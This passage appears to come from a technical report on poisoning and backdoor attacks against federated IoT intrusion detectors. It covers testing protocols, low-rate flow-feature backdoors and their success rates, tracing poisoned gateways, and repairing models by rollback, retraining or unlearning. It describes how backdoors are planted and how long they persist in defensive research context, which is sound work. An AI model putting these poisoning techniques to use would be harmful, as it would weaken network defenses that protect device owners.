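The gateway needs a separate check that it has identified each device's type correctly. DÏoT's method misidentifies about one device in 55, and that device's samples would go to the wrong model. An attacker might also build a device that imitates another type in order to poison that type's model. A manufacturer's certificate would confirm the device's type. If a device has no certificate, the gateway can let it use the network but exclude its data from training.

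Owner approval offers no protection if the owner is the attacker. Someone could buy several gateways, leave their software untouched and connect malicious devices to each. Only the service can limit this, for example by checking for many new accounts with the same rare product. This check would be most useful for device types with few gateways, where a handful of purchases could produce a high PMR.

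### What tested filters discard

No published study appears to have tested a gateway filter against the 2020 attack. The closest federated design is *SecFedNIDS* (2022), an intrusion detector that filters models at the server and training samples at the clients. The client filter compares how each sample activates the neural network with the typical pattern for its labeled class and removes samples that do not match. This test suits mislabeled data, but DÏoT has no labels apart from the implicit "normal", so it would need a different one. WeiDetect and GShield, the two 2025 defenses described earlier, filter models at the server but not training samples.

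*Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* tested a filter on a centralized intrusion detector. Poisoning reduced the detector's accuracy to 0.5 in most settings. The filter, which groups nearby samples and removes outliers, restored accuracy to about its original level, or slightly above it, on both datasets. However, it had access to all the training data, while a gateway has only its own.

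Accuracy after filtering also doesn't measure how much harmless data the filter discarded. Cretu and colleagues give a rough indication for their voting method, using Anagram, which stores short byte patterns. On the busiest server, the model of rejected traffic held 2.3 million patterns, compared with 1.2 million in the cleaned model. On the other two servers, rejected patterns made up 12% to 14% of the total. Known attack packets were very rare in this traffic, so most of the rejected patterns were probably harmless, such as random strings in cookies. These figures count patterns, not packets, so they are not strictly false-rejection rates.

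The false-rejection rate matters because most gateways are clean. Suppose 1,000 gateways each hold 3,000 benign packets, and one of them also holds 600 malicious ones. A filter that catches 90% of malicious packets and wrongly rejects 5% of benign ones would remove 540 malicious packets and 150,000 benign ones. It would lower the PDR at the poisoned gateway from 20% to 2.1%, but would remove only benign packets at the other 999.

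A filter removes the packets that look least like the rest, such as those from a monthly self-test or a rarely used function. If it removes the same kinds of packets at every retraining, the model never learns them, and the device may trigger a false alarm each time it sends them. Losing a random 5% of the packets instead would hardly affect the model.

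## Testing a deployment and repairing a poisoned model

To find out whether hijacked devices could poison its detector, an operator has to test the whole path from a device's traffic to the shared model. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues tested the gateway's alarm and the poisoned training separately but not together.

### A test protocol

The test needs an isolated copy of the system. It should use the real gateway software, aggregation rule and retraining schedule, but have no connection to the internet or the production server, so that no test backdoor can reach customers. The protocol has five steps:

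1. Choose which devices are compromised, and let that decide which gateways receive poison.
2. Leave the gateways' training code and updates untouched.
3. Replay recorded malware traffic over the test network, so that each gateway captures, checks and labels it like any other traffic.
4. Vary the PDR and the PMR, and include runs with no poison at all.
5. Repeat each combination with different random seeds, household recordings and compromised devices.

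Choosing which devices to infect in a test, instead of which gateways, changes the PMR and PDR. Suppose 50 homes have one camera of a certain type, 50 homes have two, and malware infects 4% of the cameras. On average it reaches 4% of the one-camera homes and 7.8% of the two-camera homes, so the PMR is 5.9%. In a home with one infected and one clean camera, the clean one roughly halves the PDR. A test that marks some gateways as malicious and gives them all the same PDR leaves out both effects.

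The PDR should rise in steps of about five percentage points up to 35%, because the 2020 experiment left a gap between 20% and 30%. The test should also include PMRs of 1%, 2% and 5%, which researchers often skip. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, tested nothing below 10% because they considered weaker attacks ineffective. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which presents a defense against label flipping, also tested attacks by 10% to 40% of clients. A low PMR may slow a backdoor without preventing it, so these runs should last as many rounds as the detector would go through in a year or more.

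Each run should record five results:

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Poison admitted | PDR among the samples the gateway stores, compared with the PDR sent |
| Updates flagged | Share of poisoned gateways whose updates the server rejects |
| Backdoor accuracy | Share of malware windows that raise no alarm |
| Main-task accuracy | Share of harmless windows that raise no alarm |
| Honest clients wrongly excluded | Share of gateways with no compromised device whose updates the server rejects |

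For example, testers might send 3,000 benign and 900 malicious packets to a gateway, a PDR of 30%. If the gateway stores 2,800 benign and 420 malicious packets, the admitted PDR is 15%, and the filter has wrongly rejected 200 benign packets.

The runs without poison provide the baseline for the other results. DÏoT missed 11% of flooding windows without any poisoning, so a backdoor accuracy of 11% on flooding would not be evidence of a backdoor. These runs also show how many honest gateways the server excludes when there is no attack. *AntiFLipper* reports that up to 14% of honest clients were wrongly excluded during attacks, and 9% in one run without attackers at the strictest settings.

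### How many poisoned gateways a round contains

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) points out that testers often assume the attacker's clients take part in every attack round. But with random selection, some rounds include none of these clients and others include several.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 gateways are poisoned, a PMR of 5%, and the server selects 20 gateways per round. The average round contains one poisoned gateway. The chance that a round contains at least four, or 20% of those selected, is

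$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{50}{j}\binom{950}{20-j}}{\binom{1000}{20}} \approx 0.015$$

About 35% of rounds contain no poisoned gateway. Over 200 rounds, however, the operator should expect about three rounds with four or more, and the chance of at least one such round is about 95%. One such round does not by itself make the attack successful, since later rounds may undo much of its effect. But a test that puts exactly one poisoned gateway in every round would never show what happens after a round with several. The test copy should therefore select gateways the way the real server does.

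### What 100 failed attacks prove

If 100 independent test runs produce no successful attack, the true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate $p$ that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.0295$$

The operator can therefore claim that the attack's success rate is below about 3%. Six failed attacks would only support an upper limit of 39%, and an upper limit of 0.1% would require almost 3,000 runs in which every attack failed.

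A run here means a complete training process with its own seed, households and compromised devices, so testing one trained model on 100 malware recordings counts as one run. Testers should also decide beforehand what counts as success, such as a backdoor accuracy 20 points above the clean baseline. The limit applies only to the malware, PDR and PMR tested.

### What label-flipping tests measure

Much of the published testing on intrusion detectors uses label flipping, which a device that doesn't train the model usually can't carry out. Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues studied a system that combines updates in stages in *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT* (2025). A few malicious participants sent updates based on data they had deliberately mislabeled. Accuracy fell by 10.53%, and the targeted classes were affected most. A defense then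 identified all the malicious participants and kept accuracy at its original 95%.

Those participants train models, so the result is about compromised clients. A camera behind an honest gateway could not cause the same change alone unless the system accepted the camera's labels.

Overall accuracy can also hide a model's failure on a single class. The early label-flipping study *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) therefore measured both accuracy and class recall, which is the share of a class that the model correctly recognizes. If a botnet makes up 1% of the test traffic and the detector misses all of it, recall for the botnet drops to zero, but overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point.

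In a smaller experiment, flipping labels mainly harmed the attacker's own model. Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, simulated three clients that trained on CICIDS2017, a public collection of network traffic. One client flipped up to 60% of its labels. Its own model's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the shared model's accuracy never changed by more than 0.02 points.

The shared model held up because the server put every client's decision trees into one model that decided by majority vote, rather than averaging. Each client trained 100 trees, so the 200 from honest clients outvoted the other 100. Muallem and colleagues expect plain averaging to do worse but have not yet tested it, and they ran only one simulation. The 84.33% is puzzling because a client that flipped a random 60% of its labels would have mostly wrong labels in both classes and should misclassify most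 traffic.

A device alone could not cause this change either, because the attacker flipped labels in both directions, while a device behind an anomaly detector can only get its traffic stored as normal.

Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could find malicious clients by testing each client's model on a shared set of traffic and looking for a drop in accuracy. This would be a poor check for a backdoor like the one in the 2020 experiment, unless the set contained traffic from the malware that the backdoor hides.

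Other types of poisoning are closer to what a device can do. Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared four of them on centrally trained detectors. Label flipping did the most harm, reducing accuracy by up to 40%. The researchers wrote all the poison directly into the datasets, so the last column below is a judgment about real devices, not one of their results.

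| Poisoning | Change to the data | Could a device cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Wrong labels | Only if it supplies the label or the gateway stores its traffic as normal |
| Outlier injection | Extreme or noisy values | Yes, within what it can send, but a gateway may filter it |
| Synthetic outliers | Fabricated abnormal samples | Only those that real packets can produce |
| Feature impersonation | Malicious samples given benign-looking values | Partly, if the malware still works afterward |

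Label flipping remains common because it is easy to simulate. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (October 2026), which studies how to remove a client's influence from a model, still represents the attack as one client with flipped labels.

### Backdoors from very few training samples

The 2020 attack needed a PDR well above 10%, but some backdoors work at far lower rates. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a detector by changing as little as 0.001% of its training data, or one sample in 100,000. The detector was a neural network trained centrally on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. Each sample summarizes one network flow, roughly a single connection, in more than 80 features such as duration and packet rate.

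The attacker changes a feature in a few training samples so that the model learns to treat a certain value as a sign of benign traffic. Later attacks that carry this value pass as benign. The backdoor for brute-force attacks (repeated password guessing) starts to work at the headline poisoning rate of 0.001%, where it succeeded 28% of the time. It succeeded 79% of the time at 0.002% and every time at 0.005%. Accuracy on unaltered traffic barely changed.

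Spelter and colleagues also developed a way to find such a backdoor after training. For each feature, they search for the smallest change that makes the model classify most attacks as benign. The search isn't enough on its own, because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. They use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's behavior, to train a second model with the same architecture on a small set of trusted data. They then run the search on both models and compare the results.

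For feature $i$, let $a_i$ be the difference between the two models in the size of the smallest change needed, and $b_i$ the difference in how often the best change succeeds. After dividing each by its largest value across all features, they calculate

$$\text{Score}_i = \frac{a_i + b_i + \sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2}}{3}$$

The highest possible score is about 1.14. When flow duration was the poisoned feature, it scored 1.07 and the next feature scored 0.67. When the total time between incoming packets was the poisoned feature, it scored 0.889, second to the incoming packet rate at 0.914. The comparison narrows the search well, but an investigator should check several of the top features.

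To remove the backdoor, they disabled the neurons that responded most strongly to it and briefly retrained the network on clean data:

| Training data poisoned | Backdoor accuracy before | Backdoor accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

The 26% left in one case is a good reason to retest after every repair. All these results come from one dataset and one type of model.

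### Could a device produce this poison?

A device controls when it sends packets, and timing features were among the easiest to exploit. But it can't change one feature without changing others. If it waits longer between packets, the flow's duration, packet rate and average gap all change. Features of incoming traffic also depend on the machine at the other end, which the attacker may or may not control.

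Better evidence comes from *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023), which limited the attacker to adding real connections to the traffic. The attacker could not change labels, remove traffic or interfere with training, but had a small sample of similar data to prepare the attack. With 0.1% of the training samples poisoned, the backdoor worked up to 70% of the time against a detector built from decision trees, and with 1% it worked 95% of the time. The attack also worked on botnet traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Against a detector that learned its own features from blocks of 100 connections, however, the backdoor worked only 7% of the time with 1% of the samples poisoned.

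A device could therefore plausibly plant this type of backdoor, though the evidence is for poisoning about 0.1% of the training data, 100 times the share in Spelter and colleagues' headline result. Both teams trained their detectors centrally, which leaves open whether federated averaging would dilute the poison.

In the simplest case it would not. If every gateway takes one training step on all its data, the weighted average of their gradients $g_k$ is

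$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all samples}} \nabla \ell$$

where $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient for one sample. The right side is exactly the step that central training would take on the pooled data, so each poisoned sample has the same influence in both systems.

Real gateways take many training steps before they send an update. A poisoned gateway's model may fit its few malicious samples early, after which their gradients shrink and add little to the update. Averaging then reduces the update's effect on the shared model. This probably dilutes the poison more than central training does, but the gateway can train on the same samples again in every later round. No published experiment appears to have measured the net effect at such low poisoning rates.

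The possibility matters because neither the gateway nor the server would be likely to notice. If 1,000 gateways hold 10,000 flows each, 0.005% of the total is 500 flows. Spreading those over 50 gateways puts ten in each, a PDR of 0.1%. An operator whose detector uses flow features should also test PDRs of 0.1% and 1%, with malicious traffic designed for this kind of backdoor.

### How long a backdoor lasts

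Once an operator finds a backdoor, disconnecting the infected devices stops further poisoning but does not repair the model. In *STAIN-FL*, Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a four-client system that detects incidents in surveillance video. After an intermittent attack ended, the backdoor still worked on more than 25% of the chosen inputs for an average of 336 rounds, or about 11 months at one round a day.

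Intermittent poisoning reached a lower peak backdoor accuracy than continuous poisoning (57% against 77%), but its effect could last longer. At one setting, backdoor accuracy took 250 rounds to fall below 25% after intermittent poisoning and 53 rounds after continuous poisoning. The attacker controlled a training client and changed only parameters that honest clients rarely update, which a hijacked camera that doesn't train the model can't do.

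*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) compares how long backdoors last after the malicious clients leave at round 400. A backdoor that the attacker optimized during training lasted more than 1,000 further rounds. BadNets, a simpler attack that adds a fixed pattern to training samples, faded gradually. Poison from a device resembles BadNets more closely, so it would probably fade too. It is hard to predict how fast it would fade in a detector like DÏoT, because clean homes have no malware traffic that would directly correct the error.

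### From the shared model to one device

To find the source, the operator first has to identify the gateways that taught the model the backdoor. Jia and colleagues developed a method for this that starts with one input the deployed model gets wrong. During training, the server saves the shared model $w_t$ and every client's update $g_t^{(i)}$ in some rounds, called checkpoints. It then gives client $i$ the score

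$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model gives input $x$ the wrong answer $y$. A positive score means that the client's updates pushed the model toward the error. With a single parameter, a loss gradient of −2 and a learning rate of 1, an update of +0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, and an update of −0.05 subtracts 0.1.

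Some honest clients also get high scores because their data contain many correct examples of answer $y$. The server therefore calculates a second score with a random input in place of $x$. These honest clients score high on both, while malicious clients score high mainly on the first.

In the main comparison, with up to 100 clients and 20% of them malicious, the method wrongly accused at most 3.8% of honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of malicious ones. It made more mistakes in some harder tests, missing 15% of malicious clients when clients' data differed most and 35% when each malicious client attacked in only about a fifth of the rounds. When malicious clients attacked in every tenth round, it wrongly accused 12.5% of honest clients. Both intermittent attacks were weak, however, with a backdoor accuracy of at most 20%.

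In two of the three attacks in the main comparison, the clients trained normally on poisoned data without scaling their updates, much as an honest gateway with a hijacked device would. Jia and colleagues note that FLDetector, an earlier method that looks for inconsistent updates during training, fundamentally can't detect clients that compute correct updates from poisoned data.

The tests used images and tweets. For DÏoT, $x$ could be a stretch of malware traffic that raised no alarm and $y$ the packet that followed. If each update has 300,000 four-byte numbers, the server would need about 18 gigabytes to store updates from 100 gateways at 150 checkpoints for one device type. The server also needs access to the individual updates, so the method can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation.

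A high score identifies only an uncompromised gateway, so the device that sent it poisoned data still has to be found. In most homes this is easy, because only one device supplies the training data for that type's model. A factory gateway with 20 identical sensors could repeat its local training 20 times, leaving out one sensor's samples each time, to find which omission weakens the backdoor. For centrally trained models, *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a finer method that traces a misclassified example back to individual training samples. Both methods require the gateway to have kept its samples and recorded which device sent them.

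The operator should then isolate the device, for instance by blocking its connections and keeping its data out of training, and save its recent traffic as evidence before anyone restarts it.

### Returning to an earlier model

The quickest repair is to go back to a model saved before the poisoning began. That date is often uncertain, because the device may have been infected long before anyone noticed. To estimate it, the operator can run the suspect traffic through each saved version and find where backdoor accuracy starts to rise.

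The poisoning will have started before that. In the earlier one-parameter calculation with a poisoned weight of 0.1, the value after $t$ rounds is $1 - 0.9^t$. If the backdoor begins to work at 0.5, the tests detect nothing for six rounds, although the parameter has already reached 0.47. The probabilities the model gives to malware packets rise before the alarms stop, so it is safer to check those and return to a version from before the rise.

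Going back to an earlier model also discards everything the model has since learned about firmware updates and new habits, so false alarms may increase. Honest gateways can restore this knowledge by training on samples collected since then, excluding those from suspect devices.

### Retraining and unlearning

If no clean version of the model exists, the most reliable remedy is to retrain it from scratch without the poisoned data. Federated unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result with less work by removing the influence of particular clients from the existing model.

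In *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods for repairing a poisoned model that recognizes handwritten digits. Six of the 20 clients were malicious. Their method, FAUN, estimates and cancels the harmful change using the malicious clients' last ten updates and a small clean dataset, then continues with ordinary training.

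| Repair | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 97.8% | – |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |

All four unlearning methods removed the backdoor almost completely. But FedRecover and FedEraser took longer than full retraining and produced a less accurate model. FAUN was about three times as fast as retraining. On a text dataset, backdoor accuracy was 2.7% after FAUN and 0.7% after retraining.

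Other unlearning methods are less reliable. In tests on an image model reported in *FedCARE* (2026), FedCARE and FedOSD eliminated a backdoor, but MoDe and NoT left it working more than 25% of the time. Unlearning also usually requires further training to recover lost accuracy, and *FedUP* (2025) notes that the number of rounds needed is hard to estimate.

For a detector like DÏoT, full retraining is often better than unlearning because the models are small, and 25 hours of traffic was enough for the Edimax plugs. Most unlearning methods also remove everything a client contributed, which is wasteful when the gateway is honest. The gateway can delete the hijacked device's samples and keep training on data from its other devices. Unlearning makes more sense for devices that send so little traffic that collecting a new training set would take months.

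These results depend on finding all the poison. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the server had correctly identified every malicious client. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) studied centrally trained models whose owners had found only part of the poisoned data. Full retraining removed just 41% of the poison's effect, because the undiscovered samples planted the backdoor again. Two methods that changed the existing model removed 83% and 94%. Suppose 25 of 100 gateways have an infected camera and the operator finds and excludes 15 of them. Ten of the remaining 85 are still poisoned, a PMR of 12%, and retraining could bring the backdoor back.

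### Retesting the repaired model

The operator should repeat the earlier measurements on the repaired model, using the suspect malware, other attacks, and harmless traffic from every affected device type. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) explains why passing a backdoor test is not enough. A backdoor has little in common with honest clients' data, so a method may remove it easily and still leave other effects of the same client's data in the model. The operator can look for these remaining effects by comparing the repaired model with one trained only on clean laboratory devices.

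Attackers can also interfere with the repair. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that keeps the "unlearned" model close to the poisoned one. The attack requires control of clients, but undiscovered compromised devices could do something similar by sending more malware traffic while the gateways retrain.

The operator should repeat the backdoor test after each of the next several rounds, before sending the new model to customers. If backdoor accuracy rises again, at least one infected device is still supplying training data, and the operator has to restart the search from the gateways whose updates caused the rise.
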